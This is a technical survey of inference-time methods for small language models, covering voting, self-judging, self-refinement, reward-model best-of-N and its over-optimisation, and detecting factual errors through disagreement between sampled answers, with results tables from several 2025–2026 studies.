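Here s is a measure of similarity, such as the overlap between short strings of characters. If s is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a majority vote. The rule therefore has the main weakness of voting, which is that an error shared by most attempts counts as agreement. A crude similarity measure adds another weakness. "The warranty runs for 12 months" and "The warranty runs for 24 months" share nearly all their characters, so s is high even though the warranty periods differ.

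Ugan, Züfle and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following*, compared several selectors on the same candidates. A 7-billion-parameter speech model transcribed, translated or summarised long recordings, or answered questions about them. It produced 17 candidates for each request: a greedy answer, 15 sampled ones, and a greedy answer made by processing the recording in separate pieces. The selectors had no information about which task each request involved. The table shows the change from the plain greedy answer in points on each task's usual measure, with positive numbers for improvements.

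| Selector | Transcription | Questions | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | +32.1 | +14.4 | +3.9 | +6.1 |
| Likelihood | +24.9 | −11.1 | −8.6 | +0.9 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | −3.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Both combined | +19.3 | −3.3 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| 7B speech model picks from all 17 | −4.2 | −4.3 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| 12B text model compares pairs in turn | −3.4 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −1.8 |

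Much of the pattern comes from the one candidate made by cutting the recording into pieces. This helps with transcription but ruins a summary, which has to take in the whole talk. Selection by likelihood still picked that candidate for 34.5% of summaries and 22.7% of questions. Selection by minimum Bayes risk tended to reject it even for transcription, where it was often the best, because it looked unlike the other 16.

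The combined method settles disagreements between the two rules with a single comparison by the speech model. Ugan and colleagues recommend it because it has the best average over the four tasks, but that average mixes different units and mostly reflects transcription. On questions and summaries, the greedy answer was still better. The gains were reliable in English and Chinese but not in German or Italian.

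### Asking the small model to choose

A judge can at least read the attempts. In the simplest version, the program puts them all into one prompt and asks the same model which is best. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this method with a majority vote, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, then named the one it considered most likely to be correct. The majority vote used the same eight solutions, so only the selection rule differed. The single-attempt column is an average from a separate set of attempts.

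| Model | Problems | Single attempt | Model chooses | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Voting beat judging by 8.0 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500 at 1.5B, and by 5.3 and 17.3 at 3B. At 7B it led by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Mirzaei describes the penalty for judging as shrinking steadily with model size, which is true on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 it was largest at 3B.

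In most rows, the model's choice was about as accurate as one attempt picked at random, and the 3B model's choice was less accurate than that on MATH-500. Position bias explains part of this. The 1.5B model chose the first of the eight listed solutions about three-quarters of the time, and because the solutions are in no particular order, always choosing the first is the same as picking one at random.

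Mirzaei also found that the model's choice and the vote disagreed less often as model size increased, on 30, 17 and then 8 of the 150 GSM8K problems. When exactly one of the two was right, it was usually the vote. From the smallest model to the largest, the model's choice was right in 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of those cases on GSM8K, and in 9.5%, 3.6% and 33.3% on MATH-500. The 7B model's choices therefore fall less far behind the vote mainly because they differ from it less often. The 7B percentages are weak evidence, since the reported gaps imply that exactly one of the two was right on only five or six problems in each set.

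The 7B result could also reverse. Mirzaei limited each generation to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. On the 109 MATH-500 problems that every method answered, the 7B model's choice beat a vote using the same compute by 2.7 points. Mirzaei tested models from only one family, with one wording of the judging prompt, so a better prompt might help. Newer models may also judge better, since Qwen3.5-9B's results improved when it chose among its own attempts at command-line tasks.

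Comparing two attempts at a time is easier than choosing from a long list, but position bias remains. Ugan and colleagues measured this bias as the chance of picking the first candidate when the second is better, minus the chance of picking the second when the first is better. It averaged 35 percentage points in a sequential tournament, where the greedy answer started in the first position and faced each challenger in turn. Comparing every pair cut the bias to 3 points, but the choices were still worse than the greedy answer on average. For 17 candidates, comparing every pair takes at least 136 comparisons, while the tournament takes 16.

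### Revising an answer instead of drawing another

A model can criticise and rewrite a single attempt instead of judging several, as in two well-known procedures, Self-Refine and Reflexion. In Self-Refine, the model alternates between criticising its solution and rewriting it. In Reflexion, the model first labels its answer correct or incorrect. It writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again only if it labelled the answer incorrect.

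Self-Refine and Reflexion both produce much more text than a single answer, and using that extra text for further attempts would also raise accuracy. Mirzaei therefore counted every token each method generated, including the criticism, and compared the method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. To estimate that vote's accuracy, he drew 16 attempts per problem, measured the accuracy and length of votes of different sizes, and interpolated between them. He ran Self-Refine for three rounds and a "forced" version of Reflexion that always retries three times.

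| Model | Problems | One greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
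| 7B | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

Self-Refine generated about five or six times as many tokens as one greedy answer, but its accuracy was the same in five of the six tests and lower in the sixth. Forced Reflexion never beat the greedy answer either. At 7B, the accuracy penalty for choosing among answers disappeared, but the two rewriting methods still trailed the vote by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

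In Reflexion's original form, by contrast, the 1.5B model marked its answer correct on all 300 problems, so it never retried. About 120 of those answers were wrong, which gave the model a false-positive rate of 100% as a verifier. Its self-assessment had no effect, but the procedure still looked good in the comparison because it used so little compute. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K problems and 31% of MATH-500 problems. Developers who use such a loop can detect this problem by logging how often it retries, which the accuracy figure does not show.

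Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, each matched for the amount of text generated, also covered choosing among eight attempts, planning before solving, and a debate between copies of the model. No method did significantly better than voting in any comparison, and in ten the method did significantly worse. Only two of those ten results remain significant after a correction for all 36 tests, so the consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than any single one. Choosing among attempts looks worse if the text a method reads is counted too, because the judge has to read all eight solutions.

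These were all maths problems with one correct answer, which suits voting. Essays and emails have no single final answer to vote on, and they contain more to criticise than a single number does. Mirzaei's results therefore don't show that revision is useless for prose.

### Reward models that improve small models

A reward model is a language model trained to output a score instead of text. Its training data usually consists of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability,

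P(a is better than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

and training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the labels. A score difference of 2, for example, means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is the better one.

Song and colleagues tried best-of-N on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two off-the-shelf reward models. They drew up to 128 attempts per question, or up to 32 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

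| Test | Greedy | Average sampled attempt | Best-of-N, two reward models | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.6% | 64.4% | 84.2% and 85.7% | 98.3% |
| MMLU-Redux | 47.8% | 50.7% | 63.1% and 63.9% | 90.3% |
| HumanEval | 58.5% | 31.8% | 62.2% and 60.4% | 92.1% |

On GSM8K, eight attempts were enough to overtake GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, which averaged 83.8%. On HumanEval, the reward models nearly doubled the accuracy of a random attempt, but most of that only made up for the damage done by sampling. Compared with the greedy answer, the gain was 2 to 4 points. Drawing more attempts eventually stopped helping on every test, although the perfect selector kept improving. (Lucky guesses inflate the perfect score on the multiple-choice questions.)

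A scorer can be smaller than the model it scores. Gupta and Srikumar used a reward model with 2 billion parameters, trained only on English, to choose among 100 responses in several languages. They compared each chosen response with a single random response from the same generator, then subtracted the share of comparisons the chosen responses lost from the share they won. The difference was more than 20 points for every generator and more than 35 for the 8B and 70B Llama models. Since another language model judged these comparisons, some of the gain may reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share.

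A small model also seems to need training to judge its own answers well. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to verify its own answers, beat majority voting. Mirzaei's untrained judge only matched majority voting at that size.

### Why more attempts can make the result worse

A reward model makes mistakes, and best-of-N searches for the attempt with the highest score whether or not that score is a mistake. Suppose that 40% of a model's attempts are right and score 0.8, and 59% are wrong and score 0.3. The remaining 1% are wrong but score 0.95, perhaps because they are long, confident and neatly laid out. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the batch includes at least one right attempt and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

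P(right) = 0.99^N − 0.59^N

| Attempts | 1 | 3 | 8 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40% | 76% | 91% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

The first few attempts help because they make it likely that the batch includes a right answer. Beyond eight, another attempt mainly gives an overrated answer one more chance to appear. The average winning score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score would see steady progress. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

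Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. They compare best-of-N with a better reference model and show that its shortfall in true quality is at most, up to a constant,

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

R is the highest possible score. C measures how much more likely the reference model is than the small model to produce the reference model's answers, so it is large when the small model rarely produces good answers. ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the small model's ordinary attempts. As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises.

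The square root appears because the average error can be small even when a rare attempt has a large error. If one attempt in 100 is overrated by 10ε and the rest have no error, the mean squared error is still ε². A batch of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including an overrated one. If only one attempt in 10,000 is overrated, its error can be 100ε for the same mean squared error, and it takes about 10,000 attempts to find it.

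Ignoring the logarithm, the best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the scorer's error to an eighth makes the best N about four times as large. In practice, nobody knows C or ε for a given prompt. Huang and colleagues also found that on GSM8K, the accuracy of several generators rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew, while the reward model's scores went up.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer which ranks every pair of outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, so when more attempts lead to a worse choice, the cause is the scorer's errors rather than the number of attempts. For imperfect scorers, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that in a broad class of selection methods, the quality of the chosen answer inevitably rises and then falls as attempts increase.

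*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether accuracy collapses as N grows depends on the highest scores that right and wrong attempts can get. If a wrong attempt can score higher than any right one, as in the example, accuracy falls to zero. If a right attempt can score higher than any wrong one, accuracy rises to 100%. If the two maximum scores are equal, the retry loop's precision formula gives the limit, with t/f replaced by a right attempt's chance of scoring near the maximum divided by a wrong attempt's. On one multiple-choice maths question, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N with an 8B reward model stayed below 80% accuracy however many attempts it used.

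### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to limit N, the number of attempts. A developer can measure true accuracy at several values of N on a labelled sample and use the value that does best. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. The paper measures a selector by how often its output beats a random attempt, and a scorer by how often it ranks two ordinary attempts in the wrong order. By those measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, though it still gets worse when N is too large.

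Choosing less greedily is another option. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, draws an answer at random, with each attempt weighted by

w = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

The developer sets β, and the program chooses λ so that the weights average 1. Scores have a maximum, so the weight does too, and a rare kind of attempt stays fairly rare however many attempts the program draws. In the example with overrated answers, setting β to 0.1 gives λ = 0.56. Overrated attempts then get a weight of 3.9, which raises their share of the output from 1% to 3.9%, and the remaining 96% of answers are right. But with β = 0.001, only the overrated attempts get a positive weight, so every answer is wrong.

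The method therefore replaces the choice of N with a choice of β. With a suitable β, extra attempts do no further harm, but peak performance does not necessarily improve. Sriraman and Block note that in the published experiments, best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better than this more complicated method. They propose their own variant, with a similar guarantee for win rates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies the principle of pessimism, on the view that reward models fail mainly on responses unlike their training data, and reports accuracy that keeps improving as N grows.

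Rakhsha and colleagues combine scoring with voting. Their procedure draws and scores N attempts, then repeatedly picks m of them at random, with replacement, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The answer that wins most often is returned to the user. No simulation is necessary, because the attempt with the k-th lowest score wins a random group with probability

(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

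With ten attempts and m = 3, the top attempt has a weight of 27.1%, the second 21.7% and the third 16.9%. If the top attempt is wrong but the second and third share the correct answer, the correct answer wins by 38.6% to 27.1%. Setting m to 1 gives a plain majority vote, and a very large m gives best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues found that setting m to the square root of N works well.

The experiments paired three small generators with two reward models on five benchmarks, using 128 attempts per question. The method beat best-of-N in 23 of the 30 combinations and tied in two. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

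| Generator | Reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Majority of the bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRM, 3B | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRM, 3B | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM, 3B | 55.0% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ArmoRM, 8B | 60.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM, 8B | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM, 8B | 52.2% | 52.9% | 56.2% |

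In five of the six rows, best-of-N did worse than a vote that ignored the scores. The larger reward model was the weaker scorer here, so size is a poor guide to a scorer's quality. On other tests, the scores helped. Gemma-2-9B reached 56.6% on chemistry questions using best-of-N with ArmoRM, compared with 43.4% using voting. On commonsense questions, best-of-N beat voting in all six combinations.

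Adding up the scores behind each answer is a simpler way to combine the two signals. With a newer 8B reward model, this weighted vote beat the majority of the bests in 5 of 15 tests. But with GRM on commonsense questions, it gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 36%, compared with 76% for a plain vote, possibly because some scores were negative, so each extra vote lowered an answer's total. Ranking the scores, as Rakhsha and colleagues do, avoids that problem. Their method still needs final answers that a program can compare, and like any vote, it makes a wrong answer that was already likely almost certain to be chosen.

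### Does a system with a large judge still count as small?

Scoring an answer takes about as much arithmetic per parameter as writing it, but scoring finishes sooner because the model can read all the tokens at once. An 8B reward model therefore needs about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per attempt as the 3B model that wrote it. With the arithmetic needed for 128 scored attempts, a developer could draw about 470 unscored ones. At 16 bits per parameter, the scorer also raises the memory requirement from 6 to 22 gigabytes. A 2B scorer for an 8B generator is much easier to justify, since it adds only about a quarter to both arithmetic and memory. Choosing an answer by likelihood or similarity needs no second model.

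If an 8B model writes five answers of 200 tokens each and a 70B judge reads them all, the judge does almost nine times as much arithmetic as the generator. The judge could write one 200-token answer itself with a fifth of that arithmetic, and its answer would probably be better. When Gupta and Srikumar compared Llama-3 8B plus resampling with a single response from Llama-3 70B, the larger model's response was still better on average.

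A larger judge can also lack information. Ugan and colleagues tried a 12B text model as a judge, which read a transcript instead of hearing the recording. Its choices were worse on average than the greedy answer in all three of its tournament formats.

A small model's memory, privacy and cost advantages disappear if every request also goes to a large model. The developer can keep them by using the large model once, to label training data for a small scorer, or by calling it only when the small model's attempts disagree, as long as that is rare. When attempts disagree, the large model may do better by answering the question itself than by grading the small model's answers, so the developer should test this first.

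## Does resampling remove factual errors?

"Born in 1819" and "born in 1820" look equally plausible to anyone who doesn't know the date, so a selector often can't tell from the text which is correct. Whether more attempts help with facts therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

### Slips, guesses and learned falsehoods

Suppose three small models each answer the question "In what year was George Eliot born?" ten times. The correct answer is 1819. The first model learned the correct year but sometimes gives a wrong one. The second didn't learn the year and guesses a plausible one. The third learned a wrong year, perhaps because many pages in its training data repeated the same mistake.

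| Model | Its ten answers | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Knows, but slips | 1819 seven times; 1818, 1820 and 1829 once each | 1819, with 7 votes |
| Guesses | 1820 twice; 1812, 1815, 1819, 1821, 1824, 1828, 1832 and 1840 once each | 1820, with 2 votes |
| Learned a falsehood | 1820 ten times | 1820, with 10 votes |

Voting works well for the first model. A single attempt is wrong 30% of the time, but its wrong answers rarely match, so the correct answer, 1819, almost always gets the most votes.

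The second model also produced the correct year once, which counts as a success for coverage. But nothing in the ten answers distinguishes 1819 from the other years, and a judge of the same size probably couldn't pick it out either. Coverage can be misleading in such cases. If a model guesses a birthday at random from 365 days, the right day appears in ten attempts 2.7% of the time and in a thousand attempts 94% of the time. However many attempts the model makes, the answer chosen by vote is still right for only one question in 365 on average.

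The third model gives the same wrong answer as the second, but with unanimous support. More attempts only make it look more certain.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it guessed three different dates, all wrong.

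Answers can also vary without including the right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling out the word letter by letter. The first model needed a different method here, and more attempts with the same one would probably not have helped.

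### Why models guess instead of declining

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns which text is likely. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name. The model can reliably state such a fact only if it appeared in the training data and the model retained it.

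"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a lower limit on how often a base model gets facts such as birthdays wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator that Alan Turing devised. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

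A second result, from Kalai and colleagues, is that a language model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. A program can use any language model as a classifier by checking whether the probability it gives a statement is above a threshold. A model that cannot represent some pattern well will classify badly and therefore also write more falsehoods. Small models presumably make more of these errors, in addition to those caused by facts missing from their data.

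These limits apply to base models whose probabilities roughly match how often they are right. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, so hallucination is not inevitable. The second stage of training could teach a model to decline, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining.

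They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9 points. The penalty plays the same role as the cost c of a wrong answer in a retry loop.

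This theory gives some reason to expect disagreement between attempts to indicate uncertainty. A base model that is unsure should spread its probability over several answers, so its attempts should vary. The second stage of training can weaken that link. In OpenAI's data on GPT-4, a large model, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. An assistant may therefore repeat a guess more consistently than its knowledge justifies.

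### Coverage rises, but voting gains little

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can recall when given many attempts. They prompted each model to write a search query, write the search results from memory, and then answer. The questions came from six benchmarks, including TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from more than one article). The table shows average coverage across the six benchmarks.

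| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5% | 36.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.6% | 40.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 37.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 48.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |

With 16 attempts, the 3B model had slightly higher coverage than the 70B model had with one. With 1,024 attempts on TriviaQA, the 8B and 70B Llama models had almost the same coverage, at 81.2% and 81.4%.

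Majority voting captured little of this. Fan and colleagues report only marginal improvements as the number of votes grew, and suggest that the same wrong answers may recur across attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tried votes over 8, 16, 32 and 64 direct answers to factual questions and hit the same limit as voting on reasoning problems, because a vote returns roughly the model's most frequent answer. A small model's most frequent answer is wrong more often on factual questions than on reasoning problems.

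Some of the measured coverage is also luck, as it is on maths benchmarks. For example, one HotpotQA question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, which a model can get right by guessing yes or no.

Luck does not explain everything, though. *Beyond Reasoning* trained Llama and OLMo models with reinforcement learning on one set of factual questions and found higher accuracy on almost all the other sets. The training can't have added the facts in those other sets, so it must have made correct answers that the models could already produce more likely. The consistent exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The base models probably lacked most of the facts it tests.

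In experiments by Fan and colleagues, longer reasoning did not help models recall more facts. At the same number of tokens, Qwen3 models did no better with thinking mode on. Drawing fresh attempts gave higher coverage than either adding "Wait, wait, wait" after an answer to make the model reconsider or asking for the invented search results in separate steps.

In one of their examples, they asked Qwen3-32B, which is above the small range, who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* was. With thinking on, the model invented search results about the director Andrzej Munk and gave a name for his mother. With thinking off, it chose Andrzej Wajda and named his mother instead. The correct answer was Małgorzata Braunek. Both answers followed from the invented search results, so a judge that checked only the reasoning would have found little wrong with them.

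### Errors that every attempt repeats

Learned falsehoods are hard to study directly because researchers rarely know what a model learned, but they can measure whether it repeats a wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They compared meanings with a model that classifies whether one text implies another, and counted two answers as equivalent if each implied the other.

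The study tested nine models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Five came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

A small model's errors are therefore more likely than a large model's to vary between attempts. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors that vary and 10 that repeat per hundred questions, while a large model makes 10 of each. Disagreement between attempts could reveal up to 80% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the large model's. Developers can use this disagreement as a warning before a wrong answer reaches users.

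Tan and colleagues' result is less encouraging for those who want the right answer, because an inconsistent error may be a guess rather than a slip, and another attempt helps only with slips. They also count an error as self-consistent only if all 15 samples repeat the same wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance of that is 0.9^15, or 21%. They would therefore usually count the error as inconsistent, although a vote would almost never correct it. The share of errors that voting cannot fix is therefore larger than the share they label self-consistent.

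The causes of self-consistent errors are uncertain. Tan and colleagues mention common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but they did not test either.

### Measuring disagreement

A program can count how many sampled answers give the same year, but most factual answers can be worded in several ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to measure how much answers disagree in meaning.

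1. It draws several answers to the same question, e.g., ten.
2. It compares them in pairs, using a model that judges whether one answer implies the other.
3. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(g) ln P(g), where P(g) is the share of answers in group g.

(Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, instead of counting them.)

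For the model that learned a wrong birth year for George Eliot, all ten answers form one group and the entropy is 0. The model that slips has groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, which give an entropy of 0.94. The model that guesses has an entropy of 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten different answers. A threshold of 1.5 would flag the guesses but pass both the slips and the learned falsehood.

Grouping can fail when one answer is more specific than another. "She was born in November 1819" implies "She was born in 1819", but the reverse is not true, so a comparison that requires each answer to imply the other separates two answers that agree on the year.

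A long answer may mix true and false statements, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which statements are false. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, scores each sentence separately. It splits one answer into sentences and draws several more answers to the same prompt. It checks each sentence against each new answer, for example by asking a language model whether the new answer supports the sentence. A sentence's score is the share of new answers that don't support it. If all five new answers support "George Eliot was an English novelist" but only one supports "She was born in 1820", the sentences score 0 and 0.8. The program can delete or flag the second sentence and keep the first.

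SelfCheckGPT needs neither a database nor access to the model's probabilities. But like semantic entropy, it compares the model's answers only with each other, so a falsehood that appears in every answer gets a perfect score.

### How good a warning is it?

Researchers usually grade such signals by AUROC, as Althoubi did for agreement. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5.

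Tan and colleagues built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error was inconsistent. The table shows their results on SciQ.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B: self-consistent | Llama 3.1 8B: inconsistent | Qwen2.5-7B: self-consistent | Qwen2.5-7B: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
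| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Trained probe | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Trained probe plus second model | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Among signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it did no better than chance on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent when 15 samples agreed on it, so new samples will nearly always agree too. Samples vary for some correct answers, which gives those answers higher entropy than the errors and can push the detection score below 0.5.

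The other rows are more informative because their signals don't depend on agreement between attempts. Those signals also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the model's own probabilities and judgement contain less evidence that these answers are false.

The probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside the model as it processes an answer. It needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and it works less well on a subject it was not trained on. In the last row, a second model also processes the answer, a second probe uses that model's internal numbers, and the program combines the two scores.

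A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Two small models may share more errors, since both of these models are larger than the small range and the 70B model stores more facts.

The second model in the table had 14 billion parameters, but a smaller one can also help. On the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B, adding Llama-3.2-3B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. The second model reads the answer only once, so this takes much less computation than sampling ten more answers, though both models have to fit in memory.

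In practice the two kinds of error occur together, and results are weaker than the best column suggests. *Distance Is All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) tested four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, with ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models.

| Signal | Arithmetic | SciQ | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the top answer | 0.83–0.89 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.52–0.60 |
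| Semantic entropy | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Distance between answers | 0.86–0.89 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.64–0.67 |

Disagreement was a good warning on arithmetic, a moderate one on school science, and close to useless on graduate-level science. The last row shows the method Nguyen and colleagues propose. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the answers lie from their average, giving more weight to probable answers. This avoids sorting answers into groups.

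For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.64 for semantic entropy, while Tan and colleagues report 0.88 on inconsistent errors. Nguyen and colleagues combined consistent and inconsistent errors and sampled at a higher temperature. They also counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference, which can pass some wrong answers, whereas Tan and colleagues used a 70B model as the judge. A developer should therefore test how well semantic entropy detects errors on the questions their model will answer, instead of relying on a published score.

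A measure that is better at flagging errors does not necessarily select better answers. When Nguyen and colleagues used their distance measure to choose one of the ten answers, average accuracy on SciQ was 67.3%, the same as when they chose by agreement. On GPQA, the distance measure raised accuracy from 19% to 26%, but most answers were still wrong.

For short answers, counting a few samples is also a noisy way to measure confidence. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, illustrate this with a model asked who sang "Thriller". The model gives Michael Jackson a total probability of 58%, but Prince gets three of the five samples. They recommend using beam search to list the most probable distinct answers and weighting each by its probability. They found that this measures uncertainty better than sampling on short questions. In another example, the model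 names Canberra as the capital of the Australian state of Victoria in all five samples. Beam search lowers the confidence from 100% to 90% and finds the correct answer, Melbourne, at 7%. This measurement is more accurate, but a system that accepts high-confidence answers would still return Canberra.

Asking the model how sure it is can add information beyond the vote share. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026), the average of the vote share and the model's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than either alone. On humanities questions, agreement among eight attempts had an AUROC of 0.71, while the combined score reached 0.75 with two attempts. Only one of the three models tested is small, at 8 billion parameters, and all three write long chains of reasoning, so stated confidence may be less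 reliable in a small model that wasn't trained to reason this way.

### Declining when attempts disagree

The simplest way to use disagreement is to withhold the answer unless enough attempts agree. As an example of what this gains and loses, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 factual questions.

- It knows 40 of the facts and gives the correct answer in 80% of attempts, with scattered slips.
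- It doesn't know 45. It has a favourite wrong guess, which it gives in 40% of attempts, and otherwise scatters its guesses.
- It has learned 15 falsehoods and repeats each in 95% of attempts.

| Agreement required | No answer | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 6 of 10 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 63% |
| 8 of 10 | 58 | 27 | 15 | 64% |
| 10 of 10 | 87 | 4 | 9 | 32% |

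(The table ignores the few questions on which a lucky guess wins the vote.)

Requiring six matching answers is clearly worthwhile. It loses about one right answer and prevents 38 wrong ones, nearly all of them guesses. Raising the requirement to eight loses about 12 more right answers and prevents 7 more wrong ones, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

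Requiring unanimity makes accuracy worse than having no agreement requirement. It removes almost all the guesses and leaves the answers the model repeats most consistently, which in this example are the falsehoods. If the model repeated the facts it knows just as consistently, 73% of unanimous answers would be correct. No agreement threshold could achieve higher accuracy, because known facts and falsehoods would always pass in the same ratio of 40 to 15.

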